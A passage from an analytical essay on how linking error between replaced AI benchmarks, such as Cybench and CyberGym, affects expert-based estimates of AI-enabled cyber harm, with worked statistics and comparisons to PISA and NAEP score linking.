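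The error bars are still useful for comparisons within one chart. For example, they are much longer for the newest benchmarks, on which few AI models have done well. But an analyst should not divide them by 1.96 and use the result as a standard error of linking. The bars also can't show how the scale would change with a different set of AI models, or how much models from one developer deviate together.

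In an appendix, Ho and colleagues use error bars to show how much the estimates vary when a different benchmark fixes the scale. This is part of their comparison of specifications, the most thorough among the four publications in the table, but the error bars on the main chart do not include any of the variation found in that comparison.

### A forecast that leaves out the error of its link

The same paper contains an example of hidden linking error. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in leading AI models' capabilities to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

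The two ends of this interval can be reproduced from other figures in the paper. GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65, and the 95% interval for the rate of progress runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. After three years, the capability would be between 4.00 and 4.66. The fitted line converts capability C to a time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

This gives 2.6 weeks for a capability of 4.00 and 30 weeks for 4.66. The interval therefore seems to include only uncertainty about the rate of progress, with the line from capability to time horizon treated as exact.

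An error in that line can change the forecast a great deal so far beyond the data. Suppose the line is correct at a capability of 2 but its true slope is 10% lower. The 17-week forecast corresponds to a capability of about 4.5, and the lower slope would reduce the forecast to about 7 weeks. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and say that interpreting capability through time horizons is fairly speculative, but a reader who sees only the interval would miss this source of error.

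They treated a similar problem differently when they estimated how quickly AI developers are reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. The calculation depends on a conversion factor, k, which measures how much capability rises with computing power. They estimated k separately for three families of Llama models and got values from 0.12 to 0.20. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, but they report a range from 1 to 50 and attribute much of that spread to k. The range is hard to use, but it shows how much the result depends on k.

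### Warnings in words

In its notes on the ECI, Epoch AI describes the shifts caused by new results only as slight, and says it may revisit the two reference models that fix the scale. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older scores in the paper that introduced the method, GPT-5's estimated capability fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and the original GPT-4's rose from 1.60 to 1.62. This narrowed the gap between them from 1.05 to 0.99 units, or by about 0.3 doublings of task length. That is only one revision, and many new results for leading AI models could have a larger effect. Epoch AI could use its past versions to calculate and publish the typical size of such shifts.

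The notes also contain a simple link with no error estimate. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points appeared to correspond roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The figures in the paper broadly agree. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI, but the paper lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with capabilities of 1.81 and 1.97. The 20-point gap amounts to 4.5 doublings with the first version or 3.6 with the second, so one doubling corresponds to 4.5 or 5.5 points. The choice of version alone changes the result by almost one doubling.

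Epoch AI reduces some of the uncertainty by excluding AI models with too few benchmark results. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks for a general ECI score and at least two within a field for a specialised one. This rule removes the noisiest estimates, but a model with two results can still be listed together with a model with twenty. An analyst using the scores in a link needs to know how precise each one is.

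The Cyber ECI comes closer to what a risk model needs, because Epoch AI publishes intervals for some of its results. The analysis that put Mythos Preview 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend also put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research. The overlap between these intervals does not settle whether the two models differ, because some errors, such as a wrong difficulty for a shared benchmark, can push both estimates in the same direction and partly cancel out in a comparison. Others could check this only if Epoch AI published the joint results of its resampling. An analyst would also have to convert months ahead of the trend into first-solve time, using another link with its own error.

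Anthropic has an internal version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, this version covers about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

This is a clear warning against converting one set of scores to the other, but it includes no estimate of how wrong a conversion would be. Most of the AI models with results on both sets of benchmarks are probably Claude models. If so, a link between the two scales would depend largely on one model family, and even a bootstrap could show little about how well other developers' models would fit that link.

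### Benchmarks replaced without a link

Developers can avoid linking error by reporting the old and new benchmarks separately. Anthropic did this when Cybench no longer distinguished between its best models and the company turned to harder tests such as CyberGym. A reader can compare Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on CyberGym without needing their Cybench scores.

This choice is reasonable for someone who only wants to compare recent AI models. But the developer's documentation gives people whose risk estimates depend on the old benchmark no way to update them. Anyone who later converts scores between the old and new benchmarks will still have to estimate the linking error, perhaps after access to some of the older AI models has ended.

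METR's change of task suite was more helpful in this respect, because Costa could fit a link to the published results from both versions. The results cover only seven systems, but others can use them to estimate the linking error and challenge the method.

### How education surveys report it

Organisers of international school tests faced the same choice decades earlier, and they did not all decide the same way. PISA publishes a link error for each subject and pair of years and includes it in the standard errors of its trends. In 2007, Monseur and Berezner found that the surveys of the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) did not. The IEA runs PIRLS, the reading test described earlier, and TIMSS, a test of mathematics and science.

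Including the link error matters most for changes of moderate size. A country's gain of 6 points in PISA reading between 2015 and 2018 could not be significant with the link error included, but it could have been without it if the sample were large enough.

A published link error may be too small. Under PISA's official link error for reading between 2000 and 2003, the link alone could explain a change of about 7 points at the 95% level. Monseur and Berezner's estimate for Japan raises that to about 27 points, more than Japan's entire fall of 24. When Robitzsch and Lüdtke used a different standard error, fewer than half of the significant changes between 2006 and 2009 remained significant.

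Including linking error does not always change the conclusions, as Martin and colleagues found for PIRLS. But their jackknife held the questions fixed, so an organisation that leaves out linking error because it is small should say which kind it tested.

PISA also has a single organisation that runs both rounds of the test, chooses the shared questions and publishes the trend, which is an advantage AI evaluators usually lack. Different groups created Cybench and CyberGym, and SaferAI created neither. None of these groups is clearly responsible for estimating how the two benchmarks' scales relate.

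### Other estimates of harm

Murray and colleagues' review of related work describes several attempts by groups other than SaferAI to quantify AI risk. Whether linking error could affect each attempt depends on the evidence it starts from.

Righetti and Halstead estimate the danger that would follow from hypothetical results of benchmarks and uplift studies. For example, they suppose that an AI system raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and they estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. Since this estimate starts from what people can do with AI help, a saturated benchmark would not make it obsolete. An estimate that starts from a benchmark score would have the same problem as SaferAI's.

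Rodriguez and colleagues looked at more than 12,000 real-world cyber incidents and estimated how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in an attack. Linking error would affect their estimates only if someone predicted the cost reduction from a benchmark score and later changed the benchmark.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of probability and harm, designed to span orders of magnitude, so a small linking error would often leave the result in the same band. If each band covers a factor of ten and the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere within it on a logarithmic scale, a 1.5-fold error changes the band in about 18% of cases and a twofold error in about 30%. But when the band changes, the reported risk appears to jump by an order of magnitude.

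None of these descriptions mentions linking error, but they are short summaries of other people's work, and Murray and colleagues were not looking for it. Someone may already have propagated linking error into a harm estimate.

### The defence that experts disagree far more

SaferAI could reasonably argue that linking error is too small to matter compared with the disagreement among its experts. In the pilot, even the largest linking error from the illustration widened the interval based on the experts' spread by only 10%. Murray and colleagues also present their results as illustrative and useful mainly for relative comparisons, such as ranking risks by priority. On this view, treating the benchmark scale in detail would add work and an appearance of precision without changing any conclusion.

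The argument is strong when an analyst compares several kinds of attack that use the same AI model. If the link places that model too low, the estimates for all the attacks will be too low, so their ranking may hardly change. The main exception is a pair of attacks whose probabilities depend very differently on AI capability.

It is much weaker for comparisons between AI models, such as a developer's new release and its predecessor, because each expert judges both models and much of the experts' disagreement cancels out. The pilot experts' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.10 log-odds per doubling of first-solve time, so for two models that are two doublings apart, their estimates of the difference in risk have a standard deviation of 0.20 log-odds.

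The two models' individual deviations from the link do not cancel in this way. If each deviation has a standard deviation of 1 doubling, as in the earlier illustration, and the two are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 doublings. At the panel's average slope, this is 0.25 in log-odds, which is more than the 0.20 from the experts' disagreement about the difference. The widening factor is √(0.20² + 0.25²)/0.20 ≈ 1.6. It would be smaller for two models from the same developer if they deviate from the link in similar ways.

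Leaving out linking error also affects any statement of confidence. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims such as 90% confidence that an AI model above a certain score would cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and linking error would widen the interval by a factor of 1.10, the true confidence is 88%, not 90%. With the factor of 1.43 from the pilot's panel mean, it is 81%. The first difference is negligible, but the second could matter to a regulator who requires 90%.

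An analyst who relies on this defence should therefore publish the comparison behind it. The factor of 1.10 comes from the pilot's real disagreement and an invented linking error, so it cannot establish that the error in an actual link from CyberGym to Cybench would be negligible.

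## Reducing the error, or asking the experts again

Evaluators can reduce linking error most easily while the old benchmark still separates the strongest AI models. Once those models all have perfect scores, nobody can collect the results needed to estimate the upper end of the link. An analyst must then accept a wider interval or ask experts to estimate the probability of harm again, based on the new benchmark.

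### Which models to test on both benchmarks

The standard error of the fitted line depends on the number of overlap models, and even more on where they lie. The table shows the effect of different choices in the 24-model illustration, where the new model is three standard deviations (SDs) above the average overlap model.

| Overlap models | Standard error of the line (doublings) | With one model's scatter (doublings) |
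|---|---|---|
| The original 24 | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| 5 more, all average | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| 5 more, all two SDs below average | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| 5 more, all two SDs above average | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| 24 more, spread like the originals | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| 24 with a wider range, so that the new model is one SD above average | 0.29 | 1.04 |

Extending the range reduces the error most and needs no additional models. Adding five strong models reduces it as much as adding 24 typical ones. Average models barely help, and even a thousand of them would leave the standard error at 0.63. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of questions through AI models that answered several of the sets, and calibrates the questions on thousands of models. Even thousands of models would barely improve a link at the frontier if nearly all of them were weak.

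The most useful overlap models solve perhaps 60% to 90% of the old tasks, because they extend the range upwards but still score far enough below the ceiling to be informative. On Cybench, Claude models passed through this range in a few months, so an evaluator has to act quickly and include models from several developers. An evaluator who is too late could give a leading model a much smaller computing budget, so that it fails some of the old tasks, and run it on the new benchmark with the same budget. This adds a point near the top, but the restricted model's scores on the two benchmarks may not be related in the same way as an ordinary model's.

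For a single model, the last column improves only slightly because the model's own scatter remains. But a wider range also reduces specification uncertainty. In the earlier example, a bend too small to detect changed the result by 0.8 doublings three SDs out, but by at most 0.2 within the overlap. If specification uncertainty fell from 0.87 to 0.2 doublings, the total linking error would fall from 1.48 to 1.06, and the widening factor for the panel mean would fall from 1.43 to 1.24.

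Costa recommends choosing shared models that span the old score range and different model families. With the noise and spread of the two real links in that study, an analyst would need about 23 to 31 shared models to detect a 10% error in the slope. For a model three doublings above the average, such an error amounts to 0.3 doublings. Costa also proposes retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models. Anyone can download and keep these models, so they remain available after a company withdraws its older products, though they may not reach the top of the range.

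### Keeping the test conditions fixed

Small changes in how a test is run can look like changes in ability. In the 1986 US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), average reading scores fell sharply in two of the three age groups. The organisers had reused passages from 1984 but changed their order, the time allowed, the other subjects in the booklet and the colour of the ink. In 1988 they gave the old and new versions to two random samples of pupils. The changes in the test had shifted scores by 2 to 8 points, depending on age, and the larger shifts exceeded every change in reading reported between 1971 and 1984.

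An AI evaluator can run the same kind of bridge study by testing several models under both old and new conditions. These conditions include the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps), the number of attempts and the computing budget. A fixed budget makes results comparable, but Costa notes that it can understate some models' abilities or change their ranking. A few runs are worth repeating with a larger budget to see whether the link changes.

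Published scores rarely meet these conditions. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts 64 benchmarks on a common scale, and the developer-reported scores are mostly from the older benchmarks that anchor the scale. Developers choose their own test conditions, so an evaluator should rerun the older models under one setup instead of copying the developers' scores.

Repeated runs also reduce the part of the scatter that is due to luck. If luck on the old benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, as in the earlier example, averaging it out would lower the standard error of the line from 0.66 to 0.57 and the total for one model from 1.20 to 1.04. For a single model, this helps as much as extending the range.

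### Anchor tasks and task-level results

Before PISA's 2009 round, the OECD commissioned an external review of the test's design. In *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, Mazzeo and von Davier recommended more link questions, chosen to represent the whole subject. They gave no target number and knew of no compelling research on how much overlap is enough. Instead, they compared PISA with NAEP. PISA's reading trend depended on 28 questions, about a fifth of the original pool, while its 2006 mathematics test reused 48 of 85. NAEP repeated 10 of its 13 blocks of reading questions and 7 of its 10 mathematics blocks between 2005 and 2007.

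Mazzeo and von Davier also advised keeping blocks of questions intact and in the same position, and using more reading passages with fewer questions on each. Similarly, hacking tasks can be drawn from more competitions, with fewer tasks from each. In the earlier example with 20 anchor tasks from four competitions, the standard error from the choice of tasks was 0.19 doublings. With 40 tasks from the same four competitions it would still be 0.18 or 0.19, but with 20 tasks from ten competitions it would be 0.14.

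Other analysts can check a link properly only if they have results for each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish these by default, together with the test conditions and each model's configuration. Its repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. With these data, an analyst can resample tasks, find anchor tasks whose difficulty has shifted, or apply a different rule for handling cheating. Future models could train on published answers, but an evaluator can release the record of successes and failures without the solutions.

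### A new panel

Asking experts about the new benchmark removes the linking error but adds the disagreement of another small panel. In the pilot, the standard error of the five experts' mean was 0.26 in log-odds. A linking error of 1.48 doublings adds another 0.26 at their average slope, for a total of √(0.26² + 0.26²) = 0.37. If three new experts disagreed as much as the original five, the standard error of their mean would be 0.58/√3 = 0.33. By this measure, asking three new experts is slightly better than reusing the five original estimates with a linking error this large. Doing better than the original estimates would take four new experts if the linking error were 1.10 doublings, and five if it were 0.66.

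But three people give little evidence of how much experts in general disagree. The t distribution gives a multiplier of 4.30 for three experts, so their 95% interval around 48% would run from 18% to 80%. For the old panel with the link, the usual approximation for a sum of errors gives a multiplier of about 2.15 and an interval from 29% to 67%. Five new experts would give a slightly narrower interval, from 31% to 65%.

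The new panel as a whole could also differ from the old one. At 244 minutes, group A's average in the pilot corresponds to 58% and group B's to 33%. If three-fifths of all specialists thought like group A and the rest like group B, all three members of a random panel would be of the same type 28% of the time. Discussion makes this worse. If a group that has talked together counts as one opinion, the standard error is about 0.74 for a new panel in a single room and 0.59 for the old panel with the link. Both standard errors are very rough because they come from only two groups.

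An analyst can also combine the two estimates. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average of the old panel's linked estimate (standard error 0.37) and the three new experts' estimate (0.33) has a standard error of 0.25, about the same as the old panel's before the benchmark changed.

### Cost and comparability

The fees for a small panel are modest. Murray and colleagues paid $200 to each pilot participant who could accept it, so three experts would cost about $600 for one attack step. The main burden is time. Murray and colleagues describe the ransomware elicitation, with its two rounds of 50 estimates, as taking weeks or months. Nine models of that size would require about 900 estimates from every expert. A link requires more test runs, but once fitted, it can be used for every risk model that uses the same benchmark.

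The organisers of a new elicitation also need to know which tasks are hard. Murray and colleagues recommend that every benchmark designed for risk assessment include a measure of each task's difficulty. BountyBench had no reliable measure, so for the nine-model study they had LLMs rank the tasks in four different ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity specialist to check a subset. CyberGym has more than 1,500 tasks, so ranking them would be a much larger job.

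Simulated experts would be far cheaper than human experts, but they are least reliable on the harder tasks, where a new elicitation is most useful. In the ransomware study, their estimates of total risk fell further below the human experts' estimates as the tasks became harder.

A new panel also makes it harder to tell whether the risk has changed. Suppose a new model is two doublings above an older one that has a direct Cybench result. At the pilot's average slope, the log-odds of harm rise by 0.36. If the old panel judges both models, most of the disagreement among its experts cancels out, and the standard error of the change is 0.28, nearly all of it from the link. If the old panel judges the older model and three new experts judge the newer one, the standard error is 0.42. Neither method could establish the increase at the 95% level, but using the link with the old panel comes closer.

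Linking is therefore better for tracking risk over time, as long as the models stay within the range the experts considered. A link cannot replace the missing estimates above that range, so there is a strong case for asking the experts again about models that solve all of Cybench. The case is also strong when the new benchmark tests skills that matter more for the harm.

### Experts who answer on both scales

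A mixed design uses the new panel to test the link. Some members give estimates for both benchmarks, and the rest only for the new one. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists similar designs for school tests. In one, two random groups each take a different test. In the counterbalanced design, both groups take both tests but in opposite orders, which shows whether the order affects the results.

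For an AI model with a result on the new benchmark, the organisers ask each of these experts how likely the harm is given that result, and how likely it is given the old-scale equivalent from the link. The organisers do not reveal that the two results are supposed to match. If the link is right and the experts consider both benchmarks equally relevant, the average difference between their answers should be close to zero.

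Comparing each expert's two answers removes much of the noise, because someone who is generally pessimistic will be pessimistic both times. In an invented example, four experts answer both questions, and the differences between each expert's two answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds. The standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√4 = 0.1, or 0.56 doublings at the pilot's slope. Two separate groups of four, with the pilot's spread, would give a standard error of 0.41, or 2.3 doublings.

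Even so, with the t multiplier for four people, the test would detect only errors of about 1.8 doublings or more, whereas with ten experts it could detect errors of 0.8 doublings. The experts also need to believe that benchmarks are informative. A difference of 0.1 in log-odds corresponds to 0.4 doublings at group A's average slope but 1.4 at group B's, so people like those in group B would reveal little about the link.

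A clear difference may mean either that the link is wrong or that the experts consider the new benchmark better evidence of danger. Their written reasons can help distinguish these, but in either case the analyst should correct the linked probability before using it. A small difference is weaker evidence than it seems if experts remember their first answer and try to be consistent. Leaving a few weeks between the two sets of questions would help.

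The old-scale answers also show whether the new panel resembles the old one. With four new experts and the original five, the standard error of the difference between the panels is 0.39 in log-odds, so this check would detect only a large difference.

### What to report

An analyst whose harm estimate relies on a link should state which models were used, what range they covered, how large each part of the error is, and how the interval changes when linking error is included. Costa proposes a similar reporting minimum for forecasts of AI progress, including the benchmark version, the linking function, and the exact model, software and computing budget. The table applies these requirements to the running example.

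| What to report | In the illustration |
|---|---|
| Overlap models, with developers, test conditions and both results | 24 invented models, treated as independent |
| Range covered, and the new model's position | New model three SDs above the average overlap model |
| Error from the choice of models | 0.66 doublings |
| Error from the choice of tasks | 0.19 doublings, from 20 anchor tasks in four competitions |
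| Specification uncertainty, with the list of specifications | 0.87 doublings, from five specifications |
| Scatter of a single model | 1 doubling |
| Total linking error | 1.49 doublings (1.48 without the choice of tasks) |
| Experts' uncertainty, and how the analyst defines it | 0.26 in log-odds, the standard error of the panel mean |
| Harm probability with the link treated as exact | 48%, with a 95% interval of 36–60% |
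| Harm probability with linking error | 48%, with a 95% interval of 31–66% |

The analyst should also give the share of simulation runs above the highest level the experts considered, which was 38% in the illustration. Listing the components separately lets readers replace any they disagree with. For example, a reader who thinks the experts had already allowed for the scatter can remove it and get an interval of 33–64%.
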